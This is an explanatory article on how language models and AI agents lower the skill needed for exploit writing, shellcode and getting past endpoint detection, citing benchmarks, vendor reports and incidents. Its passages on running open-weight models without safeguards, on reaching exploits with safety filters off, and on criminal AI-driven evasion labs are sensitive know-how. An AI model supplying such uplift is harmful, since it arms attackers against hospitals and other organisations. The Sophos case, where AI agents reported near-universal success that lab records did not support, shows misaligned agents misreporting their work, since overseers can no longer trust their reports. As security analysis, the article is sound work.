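# How specialised hacking techniques become widely available through AI

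## What made an attack technique a specialist skill

A computer intrusion is an unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, usually to steal data, extort money or do damage. Some of the techniques used to take years to learn, so the people who had mastered them were mostly career criminals, spies and the professional testers whom companies pay to attack them. General language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now supply part of that expertise to people who lack it. A technique is commoditised when people who could not carry it out themselves become able to get it cheaply and repeatably. Commoditisation affects everyone's security because ordinary organisations are protected partly by attacker scarcity, meaning that few people can carry out an expert intrusion. How much of that protection remains depends on the number of capable attackers, which are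 people or groups able to break into a target with a stated level of defence, through their own skill or with tools.

### From first access to damage

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which sorts actions by their goal, such as stealing passwords or moving from one machine to the next. *Hacking with AI*, a paper from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, condenses the catalogue into five phases. The attacker first studies the target, then gets in. In the third phase the attacker gains wider permissions and spreads to other machines, and in the fourth does whatever the attack was for. The fifth phase, avoiding detection, runs alongside the others.

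According to the British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the first trace of an intruder in the October 2023 attack dates from 23:29 on 25 October, on a server that outside contractors and IT staff used for remote work. The attackers destroyed much of the evidence, so nobody knows for certain how they got in, but the most likely explanation is a stolen or guessed password for a privileged account. The server did not require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity. In its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, attributed the escalation of the attack to an administrator account without this protection.

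Three minutes after leaving the first trace, the intruder was moving around the network. Monitoring software blocked the activity within the hour. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. Early on 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. The gang, Rhysida, took about 600 gigabytes in all, just under half a million documents, then encrypted or destroyed much of the library's server estate. When the library refused to pay, the gang put the data up for auction and then published it online.

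Ireland's health service, the HSE, suffered a slower version in 2021. According to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, on 18 March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers first reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and set off their ransomware on 14 May. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the ransom demand at almost $20 million and the HSE's costs for 2021 alone at €51 million. The same intruders got into the networks of the Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. Both acted on alerts from their monitoring, and neither suffered widespread encryption. The HSE had only an antivirus monitoring service, with regular hours of 8 am to 6 pm and someone on call overnight.

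Neither gang seems to have needed a brilliant way in. The HSE and Beaumont differed in what happened after entry, and a crew that could cripple the HSE could not do the same to Beaumont. Calling an attacker "capable" therefore means little without stating the level of defence.

### Three techniques that took experts

An attacker who has no password to steal may break in through a software flaw instead. An exploit is code or input that uses such a flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. Shellcode is the small piece of machine code that runs once the exploit has succeeded, and it gives the attacker a foothold on the machine. Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?*, call shellcode especially time-consuming and technically challenging to write, because programmers write it in assembly language. Assembly is barely one step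 above the processor's own instructions and has none of the conveniences of an ordinary programming language. The code often has to fit into the small space the flaw leaves open, and one mistake usually crashes the program under attack.

Once inside, an attacker has to deal with the security software. Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, watches the behaviour of programs on a computer and flags or blocks attacks. It can determine whether an attack succeeds. At the British Library, one product stopped the encryption from running on laptops and desktops, while older protective software on the servers failed to. An attacker can broadly either hide from such a product or disable it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reflected this difference in April 2026 by splitting the old category of "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Both approaches required in-depth knowledge of the operating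 system and a good idea of what the product watches. That knowledge also became outdated, since vendors keep changing their products. An intruder usually cannot see the defender's screen either, so may not find out that an alarm has gone off until the connection drops.

A digital certificate is an electronic credential in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person, website or software maker. Computers check these credentials automatically, so an attacker with a stolen, forged or wrongly issued certificate can pass as a trusted user or make a malicious program pass as a trusted one. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes related methods, in which intruders abuse trusted processes to disguise their malware, or log in with legitimate credentials and use the network's own tools, which may be stealthier than bringing their own. Certificate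 abuse took more specialist skill because few people, even among the administrators in charge of them, understand certificates well. The rules on who may obtain which certificate are in settings that most staff never open, and an attacker had to know both the cryptography and how large organisations handle logins to find a mistake they could exploit.

In all three techniques, an attempt that is almost right still fails, and the attacker often learns little about why. This largely explains the years of training. Beginners could easily read about the methods, but they also needed a practice lab, a lot of patience and preferably someone to tell them what had gone wrong.

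### Skill, ability and the three tests

In the July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person understands, from ability, which is what a person can get done. Schneier argues that the two terms meant the same thing for most of history and that computers separated them. His example of skill is L0pht, a group of seven hackers who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. There was some bravado in that claim, but whatever they could do came from understanding how the systems worked. His example of ability without skill is the "script kiddie", the hackers' term of contempt for someone who runs attack tools that other people wrote.

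Schneier also argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches someone how to poison also instils a code of ethics, which people who acquire the ability overnight miss. The comparison fits hacking loosely at best, since many skilled intruders taught themselves outside any profession and ransomware gangs evidently have the know-how. It is more plausible that needing years of practice deters people whose interest is casual.

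Commoditisation is the growth of ability without a matching growth of skill. It has happened to a technique when the user does not need to understand it, the price is low, and the result is repeatable, so that it works on the next suitable target as it did on the last. A technique can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Someone who hires an expert intruder does not need to understand the technique, but pays an expert's price. Exploit code from the internet is free, but for years it usually did not work unless an expert repaired it.

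### How attack skills spread before language models

By the mid-1990s, any "marginally computer-literate person" could quickly find basic information on hacking tools and techniques, according to *Information Security* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Some young hackers still had a teacher. In February 1998, two teenagers from Cloverdale, California, got into at least 11 US Defense Department systems under the guidance of an older Israeli teenager (National Security Archive, 2023). But a mentor can coach only a few pupils, so skills taught this way can't spread as widely as a script that anyone can copy.

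The best-known script kiddie was a teenager who used the name Mafiaboy. In February 2000, floods of junk traffic hit Yahoo, eBay, Amazon, CNN and other large websites, and the authorities charged him that April. The attack relied on an existing script and required no serious knowledge of networks, IT World Canada reported. Security experts at the time saw him as a clumsy copycat who had drawn attention to himself online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker Case Arrest Belies Real Challenge, Experts Say*. He could disrupt major websites without much skill, but he lacked the skill to avoid being caught. Flooding a website is also much cruder than breaking into a defended network.

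Break-ins were harder to package. H. D. Moore, then a professional tester at a small security firm, found public exploits useless for professional work because they usually had obsolete shellcode built in and lacked the information needed to adapt them (Moore, 2010, *Metasploit and Money*). Moore responded with Metasploit, a free toolkit for authorised testing, which came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. For the second version, in April 2004, Moore and a partner raised the number to 19 and rewrote every one from scratch. Seasoned exploit developers dismissed it as a "script kiddie tool". That was a fair prediction of who would use it, but it overlooked the toolkit's main benefit, which was that a handful of experts had done the repair work once, to a common standard, so that users no longer had to do it each time.

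The collection grew to 1,000 exploits by December 2012, according to Rapid7, which had bought the project. Around the same time, Moore said in TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* that the installer was downloaded about 65,000 times in a typical month. The security strategist Joshua Corman had by then coined "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the rate of Metasploit. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) explains that a user can quickly combine an exploit with a payload, which is far less complex than hand-coding an attack, and that newly public exploits typically became Metasploit modules very fast, sometimes within hours. People have disputed whether publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers for as long as the tools have existed. For the flaws it covered, Metasploit came close to passing all three tests, but somebody skilled had to write each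 module first, and the modules did not work against targets that had fixed the flaw.

Criminals then turned the same division of labour into a business. Under ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes and maintains the ransomware, and outside "affiliates" carry out the attacks. LockBit was the most widely deployed ransomware in the world in 2022, according to CISA (2023), which credited its success partly to a point-and-click control panel that let people with less technical skill use it. According to the full advisory, on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, affiliates could pay through a mix of upfront fees, subscriptions and a cut of the profits, and they received the ransom before passing on the group's share. A cut of the profits meets the test of price because an affiliate can pay it out of the proceeds. TechRepublic's *CISA advisory on LockBit* puts US ransom payments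 since 2020 at $91 million from about 1,700 attacks, an average of roughly $53,500 per attack, including attacks where the victim paid nothing.

The panel simplified the deployment of the ransomware, but an affiliate still needed a way into the victim's network and a way to stay there unnoticed, whether through personal skill or paid help. So by the early 2020s, criminals could rent the tools for the last stage of an intrusion, and anyone could download ready-made exploits for the first, but the work in between still required judgement about the particular network.

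### What language models add

A toolkit module does only the job its author packaged, but a language model can write code for cases nobody packaged and suggest what to try when the first attempt fails, which used to be the mentor's role. The resulting gain is called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. One would expect novices to gain the most because they start from nothing, as Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*.

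In June 2023, the DFRLab researchers ran a small test of this, giving four people, three of whom had never written code, a week of online hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped the novices get to working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when its answers were false. A test of four people is weak evidence, and the models of 2023 are long out of date. Still, anyone who relies on AI for work they couldn't do themselves faces the same difficulty, because someone or something has to check the work.

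AI agents take over part of the checking. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. It works towards a goal by running a command, using the result to choose the next one, and repeating. When the code fails, the error message goes back to the model, so the novice does not need to understand it. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets a language model plan and carry out the stages of an intrusion in this way. Developers usually build these frameworks for authorised security testing, as Moore built Metasploit. Underground markets now sell criminals pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which announces an international expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

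How freely these techniques spread depends a good deal on who controls the model. When people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's supervision. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, Bengio's group considers misuse of these models harder to prevent and to trace. Schneier expects people to share them without guardrails, much as script kiddies shared their tools.

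Researchers measure models' hacking ability with two kinds of exercise that people had long used for training. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the player breaks into a prepared system and proves it by finding a hidden string of text. An AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams at one big security contest in 2025, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. CTFs are easy to score, but most are self-contained puzzles that the organisers know can be solved. A cyber range is a simulated network where people can try attacks safely. The attacker has to get from the first machine to the last, as the intruders at the British Library did. Some ranges include working security software and live defenders, but many do not. Success on an undefended range is evidence about networks like the HSE's in 2021 rather than ones like Beaumont Hospital's.

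## Shellcode and exploit code

The common kinds of shellcode have been free to download since the early 2000s, while a new exploit for a well-defended program could still take an expert weeks to write in early 2026. The easiest of three distinct tasks is producing standard shellcode, which does a common job such as giving the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Adapting a known exploit is harder, because code that works against one version of a program often fails against another. The hardest is building an exploit for a newly found flaw, with no published one to copy.

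### Why shellcode stopped being the bottleneck

Writing shellcode in assembly gives the programmer full control over how code and data are laid out in memory, and it keeps the result compact. But assembly has no variables, as Liguori and colleagues point out, so the programmer has to remember which of the processor's few storage slots holds which value. A task that takes one statement in Python can take several instructions in assembly.

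However, little of this work depends on the victim. Code that opens a command line on a given processor and operating system works much the same way whichever flaw the attacker uses, so an expert only had to write it once. Public databases collected working examples, and toolkits such as Metasploit included their own. Experts were still needed for unusual cases, for instance when a flaw left too little room for the standard version.

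Exploits are much harder to reuse. Making a flawed program crash is a fairly early step, and the attacker then has to turn the crash into precise control over the program's memory. Learning to do this typically takes years of specialised training and practice, according to Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws. The rewards reflect this difficulty. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) explains that Google pays researchers who take control of the current version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The first to do so through a given flaw receives $10,000, even if the flaw is already public.

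### Translating English into shellcode

The first researchers to generate shellcode from plain language treated it as a translation problem, in which the user described a step in English and the model returned the assembly for it. In *Shellcode_IA32*, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) released a dataset that paired assembly instructions with English descriptions, and used standard machine translation methods to set a baseline. Their larger 2022 study used 3,200 snippets from real Linux shellcode in public databases.

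Similarity to a reference answer is an unreliable measure of success, because generated code can match the reference almost perfectly and still not work, or look quite different and be correct. The study therefore also checked whether the code compiled, whether it did what the description asked, and whether the snippets formed a complete working program. Of 30 whole shellcodes, 16 passed the last check, which was the strictest.

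That was a good result for the time, but it would not have helped a beginner much, because somebody still had to describe the program step by step, which requires knowing how shellcode works. The researchers aimed to help developers who could not recall a snippet or were not yet confident enough to write it. The training data needed experts too. *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation* (2023) extended the dataset, using descriptions written by three authors with expertise in assembly and security. This research is now mainly of historical interest. Toolkits had already made writing shellcode the easiest task to avoid, and general models have since overtaken the specialised ones.

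### From assistants to agents

The next step was to let a model run its code and see the results. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) traces this work from 2023. In 2024, one group built agents on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, that created exploits for known flaws and later for unknown ones. Another group found that models could solve hacking challenges when similar tasks were well documented in public blog posts and walk-throughs, which is close to adapting a known exploit. The models were unreliable. In one search for a Linux flaw that Happe describes, 8 of 100 runs identified it correctly. In an early test by the security company Forescout, only three models helped produce a reliable exploit, and even those needed a lot of effort from the user.

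The security researcher Sean Heelan published a much stronger result in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan built agents on two models that anyone could pay to use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had them write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of Heelan's agents had found the flaw, so there was no public exploit to copy. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, which had various goals and various modern defences switched on. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

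Most of the challenges took less than an hour. Each agent got ten runs, and a run that used its whole allowance cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk from a version of QuickJS whose file-writing functions had been removed, despite several layers of protection. GPT-5.2 took just over three hours to do this. The successful run cost about $50, or about $150 including the other runs Heelan had going at the same time.

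QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so the experiment does not show whether the same agents would succeed against those browsers' engines. The agents also relied on known gaps in the defences, but Heelan notes that human exploit developers usually do too.

Heelan gives two conditions for a hacking task to become "industrialised", meaning that its output is limited more by the budget for running models than by the number of experts. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and check its results quickly and accurately. Exploit development meets both conditions unusually well because the agent can attack its own copy of the target any number of times and can clearly tell whether an exploit lets it do something forbidden. Moving through a victim's network is different because a wrong action may alert the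 defenders and end the attempt.

However, the check has to be reliable. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits*, a weak source because it is an unsigned post, describes a 2025 system that turned written descriptions of flaws into demonstration attacks, with a reported success rate of 36%. Other researchers checked its output by hand in 2026 and found that 71.5% of the reported successes were invalid. The novices in the DFRLab test had the same problem with ChatGPT, and using a second language model as a judge does not necessarily solve it. A test is much harder to fool if the exploit must fetch a secret that only a successful attacker could read.

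### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's strongest public model at the time. Both models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines web code even after an exploit succeeds, so these were not complete attacks on the browser.

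In other work, with the defences on, the team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote exploits that took full control of the machine for more than half of those. All of the flaws were public, and a few had published walk-throughs, which the model sometimes consulted. One of the more complex exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, with no human help after the first request. That flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the standard protections did not apply to it.

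Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Still, expert testers said some of the exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

The most relevant evidence for commoditisation is an anecdote. According to Carlini and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The result is impressive, but the number of such attempts is unknown, and a software engineer at an AI company has far more technical skill than a complete beginner.

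### Tests on hundreds of flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark published in May 2026, contains 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to build an exploit from it. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the team repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

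These totals understate what the models can do, since each had one attempt per task and some of the flaws cannot be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the authors' estimate that 60–70% are exploitable. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $260 for each exploit that worked with defences off.

Lee and Brumley used fewer targets and harder conditions. Their benchmark has 41 flaws in V8. All the normal defences are on, and the model gets the patch that fixed the flaw. Eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but GPT-5.5 was the only one of them to gain full control, on a single flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not one of the eight, gained full control on 18 flaws.

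*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of those exploits, written by Mythos Preview, worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters to criminals because they may get only one attempt at a target.

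Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and companies had sharply increased their spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw. Models that could find flaws were therefore already widely available, but the ability to turn a flaw into an attack was scarce.

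By September even the harder benchmark had stopped being useful, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39% on the new version, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the user opened a file.

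The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware without planting any flaws for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category, "elite". This is well beyond the exploit building that Heelan's agents had shown in January, but Astra still could not exploit the best-protected targets.

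### Turning patches into exploits

When victims are slow to install updates, attackers can exploit flaws that have already been patched. They can locate such a flaw by comparing the program's code before and after the patch. Security specialists call it an "N-day", for the number of days since it became public. Building an N-day exploit is easier than building one for a flaw the attacker must first find without a patch as a guide, but harder than adapting an exploit that already works.

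Attackers used to take long enough to develop an exploit for a patched flaw that people who updated within a few weeks were protected. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

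The Anthropic team gave Claude models 18 recent Firefox patches, with the company's safeguards turned off. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer public model, produced two, and two older public models produced one each. As in the April test, the target was Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own rather than the whole browser.

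Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of it. Mythos Preview could crash the system through 18 of 21 patched flaws, and it used eight of them to give an ordinary user account full control. This cost a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. None of the public models completed an exploit. These flaws only help an attacker who can already run code on the machine, so they would be a second step in an intrusion.

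A success rate of eight in 21 is enough for an attacker who wants to break into unpatched machines and usually doesn't care which flaw makes that possible. Failed attempts on a private copy of Windows cost money but don't alert anyone. Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it on every machine that is still missing the patch. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

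They conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". The evidence for the cost is stronger than the evidence for the claim about expertise, because Anthropic's security researchers chose the flaws, prepared the test machines and built the automatic checks. A beginner would have to do the same work or find someone else's setup, which is easy to share once it exists.

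### Which tasks are now a commodity

Standard shellcode meets all three tests of a commodity: users do not need to understand it, it is free, and it works repeatedly on the systems it was written for. Toolkits made it a commodity long before language models existed, so it is a poor example of a skill that AI has made common. Models do make shellcode available for unusual cases that no toolkit covered.

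Adapting a known exploit is probably also close to being a commodity, but the evidence is indirect because none of the large 2026 tests measured it separately. Public models without safeguards have built some exploits from a patch alone, and starting from working code should be easier. At Heelan's prices, an attempt costs tens of dollars, but the agent needs a copy of the target to test the exploit on.

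The main obstacle is getting past the safeguards on a capable model. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately is not subject to such filters. *GLM-5.3*, the model page for an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, lists 105 ExploitGym successes in two hours, not far below GPT-5.5's 120.

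Exploits for newly found flaws in well-defended targets are not yet a commodity. At $2,000 each, they are already cheap compared with the $10,000 the market pays, and the results are repeatable enough for attacks on unpatched machines. But the strongest results came from models whose developers restrict this use. Anthropic provides its Mythos models through access tiers, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Without such access, an attacker still needs an expert for most hardened targets.

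Heelan was "almost certain" in January that the public models of the time could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers, cameras and similar small, poorly defended devices in less than a week. The QuickJS results make this prediction plausible, and public models have improved since. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, which would bring much of the harder work within reach of people who could never have done it themselves.

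## Getting past endpoint detection

Evasion methods don't last as long as shellcode or exploits. The maker of an EDR product can change what it detects at any time, so a method that worked last month may fail today on every customer's computers at once. To make evasion common, a model would therefore have to keep finding new methods as the old ones stop working, rather than get past a product once.

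### What the software watches

Older antivirus software mostly looks for signatures, which are patterns from malware that somebody has already analysed. Rewriting the malware is often enough to get past it. In a June 2026 break-in, an intruder with stolen login details used an AI-written script to map the victim's network. Signatures are ineffective against one-off code like this, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), which draws on findings by the security company Huntress.

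EDR concentrates on what programs do. A sensor on each computer records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which other machines they contact. Products typically send this record to a central system, where rules and statistical models search it for combinations of events that suggest an attack. An administrator's tool may routinely list all of a network's users, but the same action looks suspicious when the program arrived by email ten minutes earlier. The product can then block the program, cut the computer off from the network or alert an analyst.

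Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is harder to evade when its sensors sit deeper in the operating system. Microsoft, which sells an EDR product, warns that attackers can easily get around one that relies only on process and script activity, either by disguising their code or by switching to another method. It promotes sensors built into Windows as the remedy. Microsoft has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, because even a well-disguised program has to go through the operating system to get files or passwords.

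A new evasion method works until the vendor learns of it. Because the sensors report from many customers, one failed attack can be enough for the vendor to study the method, write a new rule and send it to everyone. A blog post by the security company BlackFog (2026) estimates that tools for disguising malware lose their effect within weeks as signatures are updated. Someone who mastered evasion in 2020 and then stopped would still understand the principles but would probably have few working methods. Attackers therefore need a steady supply of new methods, which they must develop themselves or get from someone else.

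### The market for switching it off

Many ransomware gangs now switch off security software before running their ransomware, rather than trying to hide the ransomware from it. Researchers call the programs that do this EDR killers. *EDR killers explained*, by the Slovak security company ESET, counts almost 90 in active use, by practically every ransomware gang, large or small. Encrypting thousands of files is conspicuous however well the code is disguised, and gangs release new versions of their ransomware so often that disguising each one would be a lot of work. A short period without an alarm is enough for them. An EDR killer typically needs high privileges on the machine, so it does not help an attacker who has not yet gained them.

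Some closed gangs write their own tools for disabling endpoint detection. More often, attackers take published demonstration code and change minor details, such as the messages it displays or the programming language. According to ESET, they almost never change the core because that would require deep technical knowledge. Metasploit's users relied on experts in much the same way.

The remaining attackers buy tools that disable endpoint detection. In May 2022 a forum user offered one for $4,000, and less than a month later another user advertised a similar one for $15,000, Security Affairs reports. Both accounts probably belonged to the crime group FIN7, to which the security company SentinelOne attributes them "with high confidence", according to The Record's *Russia-linked FIN7 hackers sell their security evasion tool to other groups*. Only one gang used FIN7's program for six months, but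 from January 2023 SentinelOne saw several gangs with updated versions.

ExtraHop's *An Inside Look at the Black Market for EDR Killers* (2024) found offers starting at $300 for a single bypass or $350 a month. At the upper end, one seller wanted $7,500 for a program with its source code. Two years later, BlackFog described sellers charging $300 and $500 for their basic versions. The $300 version covered consumer antivirus, and buyers had to pay extra for the EDR products that large organisations use. The lowest prices have barely moved since 2024, and an advert does not prove that the product works, so these adverts are not evidence that AI has made evasion cheaper.

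The terms of sale are more informative than the prices. One seller in ExtraHop's survey charged $1,500 a month for support for each security product, with a minimum order of $7,500, and accepted no more than seven clients. The advert didn't explain the limit, but having few clients would delay a vendor's discovery of the method. Buyers want upkeep too, and *TA Phone Home* (Thomas et al., 2025) quotes a forum user who was looking for several ready-made solutions "with regular support/subscription". These arrangements suggest that evasion takes continued work, since people don't usually pay monthly for something they only have to learn once.

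Some affiliates no longer need to find their own EDR killer because their gang supplies one. When ESET published its survey, it knew of only one ransomware-as-a-service group, the now-defunct RansomHub, that had given affiliates a killer of its own. In June, ESET (2026) reported that Gentlemen, one of the year's most active gangs, was developing and maintaining a whole set for its affiliates, including one with at least eight variants. For an affiliate of such a gang, switching off EDR nearly passes all three tests of a commodity, because the affiliate does not need to understand the method, pays little or nothing extra for it and can use it on one victim after another. This lasts only as long as an expert keeps the set up to date.

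Vendors can't always stop a known method from working. Of the killers in ESET's survey, 54 abuse flaws in a total of 35 legitimate drivers, which are low-level programs that Windows trusts. Blocking such a driver everywhere could break software that customers depend on. According to BlackFog, newly abused drivers take weeks to months to appear on Microsoft's blocklist. In February 2026, Huntress analysed an intrusion in which the attackers used a driver even though its certificate had expired and the issuer had revoked it. A method that relies on something defenders are reluctant to block can therefore keep working long after its discovery, whereas a disguise may last a few weeks.

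### Outflank's experiment

All of these suppliers depend on human experts. In 2025 Kyle Avery of Outflank, a security firm that attacks its clients' networks to test them, tried to move some of that expertise into a small model. It had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the large AI companies. Avery points out in *Training Specialist Models* that these companies concentrate on broad fields such as mathematics and competitive programming. They also restrict the use of their models for security testing. Avery wanted to show that a small team could do better in a neglected niche by training a specialist model, and chose as the example malware that evades security software.

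The training took three months and cost about $1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. The finished model wrote malware that completely evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, about 8% of the time. Avery told the news site Dark Reading that Anthropic's AI managed this less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5%. Tom's Hardware was not very impressed by the 8% rate, since most script kiddies would expect a tool that simply works.

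An 8% success rate is probably more useful to an attacker than it sounds. It means one success in every 12 or 13 attempts on average, and a model of this size is cheap to run. Anyone with a copy of the security product can test the attempts on it and discard the failures before targeting a victim. The $1,500 price somewhat understates the effort involved, because it excludes three months of a specialist's time, but only the first user has to spend that time. Avery planned to release the model alongside a talk at the Black Hat security conference that August, and the people who downloaded it would not need to know how to train one.

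Releasing the model also gives it to Microsoft, which can generate as many samples as it likes and adjust its product to catch them. Microsoft does not appear to have published a response to the experiment. It argues more generally that the AI capabilities that help attackers can also improve "detection engineering", the work of writing and testing detection rules. In the month of Avery's talk, Microsoft introduced Project Ire, an AI agent that takes suspicious software apart and decides without human help whether it is malicious. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an autonomous AI agent that identifies malware* (2025), Project Ire produced enough evidence to justify automatically blocking one sample from an advanced hacking group, which no human or machine at Microsoft had done before.

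Both sides can retrain. The vendor has far more data and can update every customer at once, but the attacker has the easier task of finding one gap. Retraining would presumably take the attacker much less than the original three months because the training setup already exists. The 8% is a single measurement from 2025, so it doesn't show which side would stay ahead.

### What changed in 2026

*Bypassing EDR with Local AI* (Zhang, September 2026) describes how an open-weight model without safeguards produced an attack program that neither of two EDR products detected, and puts the computing cost at about $5. The test covered only two products in one laboratory, and Zhang is a professional tester who knew what to ask for and how to confirm that the program worked.

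Criminals are trying the same thing. Anthropic has described a ransomware seller who relied on Claude for evasion, and Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* documents a more elaborate effort by someone it links to ransomware and data theft. The attacker built a lab to test malware against several EDR products and gave AI agents different jobs in it. Claude Opus 4.5 powered the agent that set the rules for the others. The attacker also told the agents to read security researchers' articles, extract the techniques and test them. The project eventually covered more than 70 techniques.

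At first the agents reported mostly failures. After several rounds they reported almost universal success, but the laboratory's records do not necessarily support that, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. Because people reviewed the results and directed the next round throughout, the case is only weak evidence that somebody without skill could do this work, though it is good evidence that AI speeds up work on evasion. A novice would have had little reason to doubt the agents' reports.

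Sophos found the laboratory because one of the computers there had registered under a customer's account and the test files set off alerts. Unlike a private copy of Windows, an EDR product is designed to report what it detects, so an attacker who practises against one risks revealing the method to the vendor before using it in an attack.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributes to ordinary intrusions. ESET strongly suspects that it helped develop some EDR killers, including one from the Warlock gang. That tool's code prints a list of possible fixes, as chatbots' code often does. But no reliable marker separates AI-written code from human code, especially after someone has edited it.

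The best evidence against alarm is *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. These ranged from programs that merely imitated an AI brand to ones that used a model while running. Only 12 had turned up on computers with the company's EDR product, and its products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. The other 97% or so existed only in test environments and a public malware database. The numbers also seem small at another vendor, Sophos. Its *Fake AI, real malware* reports that analysts tagged 86 cases for AI involvement in the year to June 2026 and confirmed 34 as genuine.

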